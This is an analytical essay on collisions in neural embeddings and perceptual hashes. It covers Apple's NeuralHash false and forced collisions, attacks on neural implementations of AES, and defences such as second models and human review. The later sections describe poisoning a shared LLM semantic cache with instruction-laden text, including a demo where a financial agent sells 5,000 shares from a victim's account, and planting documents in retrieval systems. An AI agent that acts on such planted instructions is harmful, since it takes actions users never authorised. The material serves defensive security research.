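None of this suggests that trained networks are collision resistant. Their weights aren't independent random numbers, and common activation functions such as ReLU and GELU don't oscillate many times. Gradient descent routinely finds near-collisions in trained networks, as Sabour et al. and Salman et al. showed. Even a collision-resistant first layer wouldn't prevent collisions at later layers. The lower bound covers only exact agreement at every output, so it doesn't rule out two inputs that agree at 99% of the outputs, which may be close enough to confuse software that compares embeddings.

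Training is also poorly suited to producing a hash, since embeddings are useful only if similar inputs have similar outputs. Shamir reports that attempts to train a network to compute AES, a standard cipher, have always failed. A good cipher destroys the simple patterns that training relies on, so the network memorises its examples and can't encrypt anything new.

### Networks that compute a hash

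Someone who sets the weights by hand can avoid this problem. ReLU units can compute the logical operations AND, OR and NOT, so a network can compute any hash function. If the network accepts only 0s and 1s, finding a collision in its output is exactly as hard as finding one in the hash function. *One-way Hash Function Based on Neural Network* (2007) proposed using a three-layer network as a hash that reduces 1,024 bits to 128. The network used a chaotic function, chosen partly because small changes to its input have large effects. But a function can be very sensitive to some changes and still have collisions that are easy to find, as the linear score shows.

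A puzzle by the trading firm Jane Street used a hand-built network of this kind. The firm published all the weights and asked people to work out what the network did. According to Jane Street's *can you reverse engineer our neural network*, it computes the MD5 hash of a short text and compares the result with a stored value of 16 bytes. For each byte v of the hash and the matching stored byte b, the last layers compute

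ReLU(v − b − 1) − 2·ReLU(v − b) + ReLU(v − b + 1).

For whole numbers, this is 1 if v equals b and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 only if all 16 bytes match, so it outputs 0 for almost every text.

One student who solved the puzzle began by treating it as a search problem. He simplified the network from about 2 million nodes to 75,000 and gave it to a program that solves systems of constraints, but the program never finished. A different kind of solver got stuck with 20,000 variables left. He then noticed that the layer widths repeated 32 times, suspected a hash function, and found that MD5 matched. The stored hash was visible in the weights, but he still needed a text that produced it. He found one by trying pairs of English words, which the designer had deliberately made possible. A list of 10,000 common words had been too short.

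The puzzle was therefore an inversion problem, and the student solved it by guessing from a limited set of texts, without finding a weakness in the hash. At the network's final output, almost any two texts collide, because both give 0. For texts of up to 32 characters, a collision at the layer that holds the 16 bytes requires two texts with the same MD5 hash. A bug made the network hash longer texts incorrectly. The network implements a hash with hand-set weights, but the hash is not collision-resistant because MD5 is broken.

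A network that computes a secure function on bits may also become insecure if an attacker can enter other numbers. Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Neural Cryptography*, the paper behind Shamir's talk, built AES from ReLU units in the most natural way and recovered its secret key every time by using such inputs. For example, the network can combine an input bit x with a key bit k by computing

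ReLU(x − k) + ReLU(k − x).

If x and k are both 0, moving x slightly in either direction raises the result. If x is 0 and k is 1, one direction raises it and the other lowers it, so the attacker learns k.

They also designed a protected version that provably reveals no more about the key than ordinary bits would. But keeping the key secret does not by itself prevent collisions. In the design that Shamir describes, every negative input has the same effect as 0, so −1 and −2 collide exactly. A collision-resistant version would have to reject any input other than 0 or 1.

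The proof of secrecy also assumes exact real numbers, which computers don't use. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, found an input value that the protection fails to round to a bit in any of four common number formats. Using this value, they recovered the first round key of a protected version of AES-128, which is the entire secret key, with only 128 queries. Limiting inputs to the range from 0 to 1 before the rounding step blocks their attack, but nobody has yet proved that the whole construction is secure on a real computer.

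## What can an attacker do with collisions, and what limits the damage?

Many systems treat two inputs as the same if their embeddings are close. A photo service can compare uploads with a list of banned images, and a chatbot service can reuse an old answer when a new question resembles an earlier one. Such a system follows a rule like

a matches b if similarity(f(a), f(b)) ≥ τ,

where f is the model that produces the embeddings and τ is a threshold. The rule uses only the embeddings of a and b. If the two collide, everything that matches a also matches b, whatever the threshold. Near-collisions are almost as bad. If the embeddings of a and b are δ apart and the system accepts anything within a distance r, every item within r − δ of a is also within r of b.

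An attacker can use collisions to make a harmless photo match a banned one, or to plant a text that a search system returns for someone else's question. Slight changes can also stop an image from matching its own copy, so image-matching systems miss some of what they are meant to find. Some false matches occur without an attacker, as happened with Apple's image hash.

### How NeuralHash worked

In August 2021, Apple announced a system for finding known images of child sexual abuse among the photos users upload to iCloud. Software on the phone would reduce each photo to a 96-bit fingerprint, called a NeuralHash, and compare it with an encrypted list of fingerprints of known images. Apple (2021) wanted the fingerprint to stay the same when someone resized, cropped or re-saved a picture.

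*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how the hash works. The phone resizes the photo to 360 by 360 pixels, and a neural network with 1.8 million weights turns it into an embedding of 128 numbers. The phone then multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix to get 96 numbers, and records each negative number as 0 and the rest as 1.

Each bit shows which side of a flat boundary the embedding lies on. A random boundary through the origin separates two embeddings at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. If all 96 boundaries are random and independent, two images therefore get the same hash with probability

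(1 − θ/180)⁹⁶.

For embeddings at right angles, this probability is 2⁻⁹⁶, or about 10⁻²⁹. At 18 degrees (a cosine similarity of 0.95), it is about 1 in 25,000, and at 1 degree it is about 59%. The last step can therefore turn a near-collision between embeddings into an exact collision between hashes.

### Natural collisions

Within weeks of the announcement, researchers had extracted the network from Apple's software. Brad Dwyer, a founder of the software company Roboflow, ran it on 1,431,168 ImageNet photos. Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021) reports 8,272 exact duplicate files and 595 other collisions. All but two of the 595 were between versions of the same picture that differed in, for example, size, crop or watermark, and the hash is supposed to match such versions. The other two were false matches, one between a nail and a ski and the other between a hatchet and a nematode worm.

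The collection contains about 1.02 × 10¹² pairs of photos. (Roboflow's figure of 2 trillion counts each pair twice.) An ideal 96-bit hash gives two different images the same value with probability 2⁻⁹⁶, so the expected number of false collisions is

1.02 × 10¹² / (7.9 × 10²⁸) ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁷.

NeuralHash produced two, which is more than 10¹⁷ times as many.

An ideal hash gives an unrelated value after any change, so it could not match a re-saved photo to its original. A hash made to detect similarity therefore cannot meet that standard. NeuralHash has to rely on features that survive resizing and cropping, and unrelated images can share those features. In both false pairs, for example, the images had plain backgrounds.

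Apple had compared 100 million ordinary photos with the real list and found three false matches. Roboflow judged this roughly compatible with its own result. The two results would agree exactly if the list held about 15,000 hashes, but Roboflow could not find out the list's size, and two collisions are too few to give a precise rate.

Later tests found that NeuralHash does much worse on faces. *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions* (Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, 2026) reported 12 false collisions among 202,599 photos of celebrities. The first appeared after about 70,000 hashes, whereas an ideal 96-bit hash would need about 2⁴⁸, or 280 trillion. The paper calls these the first natural exact collisions in NeuralHash, although Roboflow had published two in 2021.

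Part of the cause is that many bits take the same value for most faces. If a bit is 1 for a fraction p of images, two random hashes match on it with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is 0.5 when p is 0.5, but 0.68 when p is 0.8. For faces, 30 of the 96 bits were set to 1 in less than 35% or more than 65% of images. If the bits were otherwise independent, this imbalance would reduce the number of hashes needed for a first collision to about 12 trillion. Correlations between bits account for the rest of the drop, to 70,000.

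Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA, a hash that Microsoft designed by hand and that many online services use to find illegal images. Its hashes are 1,152 bits long, and two images count as a match if their hashes are within a chosen distance. The table's last column gives the length of an ideal hash that would collide equally often. The ImageNet row uses Roboflow's count.

| Hash and images | Number of images | False collisions | Equivalent ideal hash |
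|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, ImageNet | 1,431,168 | 2 | 39 bits |
| NeuralHash, photos without people | 202,599 | 0 | – |
| NeuralHash, faces | 202,599 | 12 | 31 bits |
| NeuralHash, heavily blurred faces | 202,599 | 270 | 26 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, distance up to 150 | 202,599 | 1 | 34 bits |
| PhotoDNA, faces, distance up to 175 | 202,599 | 32 | 29 bits |

Finding no false collisions among the photos without people is consistent with Roboflow's result, because at the ImageNet rate a collection of that size would contain 0.04 false collisions on average.

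The face results probably overstate the problem for ordinary photo libraries, since the collection consists mostly of celebrities facing the camera. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel had no access to the illegal images. Their headline error rates give the share of images that falsely match any other image in the same collection, whereas a phone user's photo could match only the hashes on Apple's list. For faces, that share rises from 0.06% in a collection of one million to 5.5% in one of 100 million. If Apple's list held a million hashes and collided as often as these faces did, about one photo in 1,700 would match falsely, compared with one in 33 million in Apple's own test.

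### Forced collisions

An attacker can create collisions deliberately. Struppek and colleagues used gradient descent to alter ImageNet photos to give each the NeuralHash of an unrelated image, and succeeded with 90.81% of 10,000 photos. The altered photos had an average structural similarity of 0.96 to the originals, where 1 means identical. Most contained patches of colour, which were sometimes conspicuous.

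This success rate applies to a fairly easy version of the task. The hashes of 20,580 dog photos stood in for Apple's list, and the target for each photo was the one closest to the photo's own hash. If the bits were random, the closest hash would typically differ from the photo's in about 29 bits, compared with 48 for an arbitrary hash. A real attacker would also have to learn some of the hashes on Apple's list, which phones stored only in encrypted form.

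Bhatia and Meng (2022), in *Exploiting and Defending Against the Approximate Linearity of Apple's NEURALHASH*, came close to forcing a collision without using the network's weights. They found that when one photo gradually blends into another, the hash changes at a nearly steady rate. By searching through blends of 250 photos, they made images whose hashes agreed with a target's in about 80% of the bits, compared with 50% by chance, but none matched exactly.

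Hashes without neural networks have the same weakness. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer (2020), in *Adversarial collision attacks on image hashing functions*, tested six learned hashes and three hand-made ones, all 256 bits long. One of the hand-made hashes shrinks an image to 16 by 16 grey pixels and records whether each pixel is brighter than the average. Knowing exactly how each hash worked, they forced exact collisions for 94 to 100% of the image pairs they tried. They had to change the images more for the hand-made hashes than for the learned ones.

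Collisions made for a learned hash rarely worked on a hand-made one, and vice versa. They transferred more easily between hashes of the same kind. All three hand-made hashes begin by shrinking the image in a similar way, so two images that collide at that step collide in all three.

Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer also describe how a forced collision can corrupt the list of banned images. Suppose an attacker alters a banned image so that it has the same hash as a harmless one, and moderators then add the altered image to the list. The system will flag every copy of the harmless image. Apple's plan offered some protection, because a hash could enter the list only if at least two child-safety organisations under different governments had submitted it.

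### Apple's further checks and the end of the plan

Apple designed the system so that its servers could decrypt information about matching photos only after an account had about 30 matches. Apple would then use a second, independent hash to compare low-resolution versions of those photos with the list. If they still matched, Apple's reviewers would look at the same versions before reporting anyone. When the first forced collisions appeared in August 2021, Apple pointed to the second hash, according to Roboflow.

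To choose the number 30, Apple assumed that one photo in a million would match falsely. This is 33 times the rate in its test, although Apple describes the margin as two orders of magnitude. At the assumed rate, a library of 5 million photos would contain five false matches on average, and the probability of 30 or more would be about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, well below Apple's limit of one in a trillion.

The calculation treats false matches as independent, but several nearly identical shots of one scene could all match. The result also depends heavily on the error rate. At one false match in 1,700 photos, the rate calculated above for faces, a library of 100,000 photos would contain about 57 false matches. An attacker who can force one collision can also force 30, so Apple added the second hash.

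These checks never faced real attackers, because Apple did not launch the system. CNN's *Apple abandons controversial plan to check iOS devices and iCloud photos* reported that Apple postponed the plan after criticism from privacy and security experts and dropped it in December 2022. According to IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt* (2023), Apple said scanning could give data thieves new openings and lead to bulk surveillance. The reported reasons did not include collisions.

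Two people whose childhood abuse appears in such images later sued Apple for failing to search iCloud for the images. A US judge dismissed the case in July 2026, ruling that federal law does not require such searches (The Straits Times, *Apple wins dismissal of lawsuit over child sexual abuse material on iCloud*). A similar suit by West Virginia's attorney general was still open at the time (Maruf and Duffy, 2026, *Judge dismisses lawsuit against Apple over alleged child sexual abuse material*).

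NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices, for a purpose the company has not disclosed. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found that a version that appeared on Macs in early 2024 had similar rates of false collisions. Apple reproduced their results and told them it was looking into solutions.

### Answers meant for another question

Running a large language model is expensive, so some services store its answers in a semantic cache, together with the embedding of each question. If a new question's embedding has a cosine similarity of at least some threshold τ with a stored one, the service returns the stored answer without running the model. One widely used cache sets τ to 0.7 by default. Some researchers recommend 0.8, which still allows an angle of up to 37 degrees between the two embeddings.

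In *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied what can happen when many users share such a cache. An attacker submits a text that contains malicious instructions but has nearly the same embedding as an innocent question. The cache stores the model's answer and returns it when someone else asks the innocent question.

Zhang and colleagues argue that this risk is inherent in semantic caches. In a good cryptographic hash, changing one bit of the input changes about half the output bits, which is called the avalanche effect. A semantic cache needs the opposite property, locality, so that "How do I reset my password?" and "I forgot my password" can share an answer. To support the argument, they prove a bound. If a stored answer is right for a fraction g of all questions and the cache returns it for a fraction h, then

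share of wrong returns ≥ 1 − g/h.

For example, if the answer is right for 10% of questions but the cache returns it for 12%, at least a sixth of the returns are wrong.

The bound is correct, but it doesn't show that collisions are unavoidable. It gives no information when h is no larger than g, and a system that compared meanings perfectly could return the answer for exactly the right questions. Locality rules out the avalanche effect, but it only requires questions with the same answer to be close. Harmful collisions arise because embedding models compare meanings imperfectly.

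The main test used 50 ordinary questions, with τ set to 0.8. When the attacker could try candidate texts on the target cache, the cache returned the planted answer for 86.9% of the questions. The rate was 85.8% for a second type of cache, which reuses a model's internal calculations instead of its finished answers. The returned answers contained the malicious content slightly less often (81.1% and 83.0%), because the language model refused some of the attacker's requests.

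Another version of the attack did most of its searching on a public embedding model and still reached 83.1% and 80.4%. Against caching services from Amazon and Microsoft, the two versions succeeded on 78% to 88% of questions.

These rates depend on conditions that a real attacker may not meet. Users have to share one cache, and the attacker's text must enter it before the victim asks. The attacker must also predict the victim's question. The test sent exactly the question the attacker had targeted, so the 86% is not the share of ordinary traffic that an attacker could hijack. The choice of public model matters too. Among four small embedding models, attacks succeeded 92 to 94% of the time on the model used for the search, but only 50 to 87% on the others.

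A false match can do more harm when a cache serves an AI agent, which takes actions as well as answering questions. In a demonstration with a financial agent, the attacker planted an entry containing an order to sell 5,000 shares. When another user asked about market news, the agent reused the entry and placed the order from that user's account.

### Planted documents

Document search returns the documents closest to a query and doesn't need a similarity threshold, so a planted document only has to be closer than its competitors. Song and colleagues showed in 2020 that one added sentence can be enough.

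Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer embedding models are still vulnerable to this kind of manipulation, but success depends on the document collection. Gupta and colleagues generated noise that could often replace a real query, though this worked much less often for one model on the NFCorpus collection. They changed only the queries, so their results don't measure how often a planted document would outrank real ones.

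Many chatbots search a document collection before they answer, so an attacker can supply false information by planting a document there. Zhang and colleagues contrast their cache attack with *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an attack of this kind. The planted document has to rank highly in the search and then influence a model that may also have read accurate documents. A cache collision avoids the second obstacle because the service returns the planted answer directly.

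### Poisoned training data

Collisions can also corrupt a model's training. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer cite *Poison Frogs!* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) as an example of an attack that makes one image look identical to another to a model. The attack is "clean-label", meaning the planted training images have correct labels.

Suppose a company takes its features from a public network and trains only the last layer of a new classifier. An attacker adds a photo to the training set that looks like a dog and is labeled "dog", but has nearly the same features as a particular photo of a goose. Someone who checks the label sees nothing wrong. Training may then move the boundary between the classes so that the planted photo's features count as "dog", which causes the classifier to label the goose photo "dog" too.

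This depends on the features staying fixed. If training also changes the earlier layers, the network can fit the planted photo by moving the photo's features towards those of other dogs and away from the goose's. A single planted photo may also have little effect among many ordinary photos of geese with similar features. The attacker also has to guess which network the company will use. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer found that collisions carried over well between networks of similar design, but much less well between different designs.

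### A second model

A second model can reject a false match if it doesn't confuse the same inputs as the first. Dolhansky and Canton Ferrer recommend combining a learned hash with a hand-made one, because their collisions rarely carried over from one kind to the other. But each of their attacks targeted only one hash. An attacker who can run both models can search for an image that fools both, which is harder but may still be possible.

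Apple would have run its second hash only on its own servers, where attackers could not inspect it. Roboflow noted at the time that nobody knew how hard it would be to fool both hashes and the human reviewers with one image. Even without an attacker, two models may make the same mistakes, such as confusing pictures with plain backgrounds. If they do, the chance that both are wrong at once is higher than the product of their separate error rates.

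A second check on a server also reduces privacy. Struppek and colleagues point out that the company must be able to see the images, which conflicts with encryption that only the user can undo. They also expect adversarial training to make the hash itself harder to manipulate, but they did not test this.

### Stricter thresholds and longer hashes

A stricter distance limit reduces false matches but misses more true ones. When Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel lowered PhotoDNA's limit from 175 to 150, false collisions among faces fell from 32 to 1, but the share of near-identical photos it missed rose from about 18% to 24%. Microsoft has not published the limit it uses.

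A stricter threshold helps less against a deliberate search. Zhang and colleagues raised the cache's threshold in steps from 0.75 to 0.90, and the attack's success rate declined only gradually. A search that gets very close to its target will pass any threshold loose enough to accept a rephrased question.

Making the hash longer doesn't necessarily help either. PhotoDNA's output is twelve times as long as NeuralHash's, but on faces it collided as often as an ideal hash of only 29 to 34 bits would. Longer hashes can also reveal more about the images. Struppek and colleagues trained a classifier that, even from a 96-bit NeuralHash, predicted the right ImageNet class 4.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

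### Secret models and keys

Keeping a model secret makes collisions harder to search for, but a model is hard to protect when it runs on users' devices. Researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's operating system. Microsoft never published PhotoDNA's algorithm, but Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel used leaked code to test it without knowing how it works. Bhatia and Meng needed only to be able to compute hashes to find near-collisions.

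A company can more easily protect a short secret key on a server. Zhang and colleagues added a secret string of five tokens to every question before the cache computed its embedding. This lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points for stored answers and 11 for the other type of cache, so most attacks still worked. Similar questions must still have similar embeddings after the key is added, so texts that were close without the key often remain close with it.

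Bhatia and Meng proposed passing each NeuralHash through SHA-256, a standard cryptographic hash. The result no longer shows how close two NeuralHashes are, which largely defeated their search and hid the image's class. But two photos with the same NeuralHash also get the same SHA-256 value, so every exact collision remains. The system also can no longer accept hashes that differ in only a few bits.

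### Exact checks, screening and separate caches

An exact check compares the original inputs after their embeddings have matched. If a cache reuses an answer only when two questions are identical, a collision between different questions does no harm. But the cache then can't reuse an answer for a rephrased question, which was the reason for using embeddings. Similarly, if Roboflow had required identical image files, it would have rejected the two false collisions but also the 593 correct matches between edited copies.

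A service could instead use a language model to check whether two questions have the same meaning. The service could then reuse more cached answers, but the check would use up some of the time and money that the cache saves, and the language model would make mistakes of its own. Zhang and colleagues did not test such a check.

They examined a filter that refuses to store improbable text, since searches for collisions often produce strange wording. They compared how improbable the attack texts and ordinary questions were, but did not report how many of each the filter would reject. Their attack already favours more natural text, and Song and colleagues had shown that fluent collisions are possible.

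Giving each user a separate cache prevents an attacker's entries from reaching anyone else, even though the collisions still exist. But users can no longer reuse answers to each other's questions, so the service has to run the language model more often and store many near-identical entries. Zhang and colleagues describe these drawbacks but don't measure them.

### Human review

People are good at catching near-collisions because the two inputs look clearly different to them. Apple's reviewers would only have had to decide whether a flagged photo showed abuse, so a photo of a nail or a ski would not have led to a report.

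But review takes time and exposes private photos to strangers. The blog Educated Guesswork explains Apple's second hash as a way to send fewer false matches to reviewers. An attacker could still try to overwhelm the reviewers with forced collisions. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel note that users can lose access to their accounts while they wait for a decision, and that false reports have already had severe consequences for some people. For 2024, Meta reported a false-positive rate of 0.12% after appeals.

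A semantic cache is meant to respond quickly, so there is no time for a person to check each answer. A service can still require the user's approval for actions that are hard to undo. In the financial demonstration, asking the user to confirm the sale of 5,000 shares would have given them a chance to stop it.
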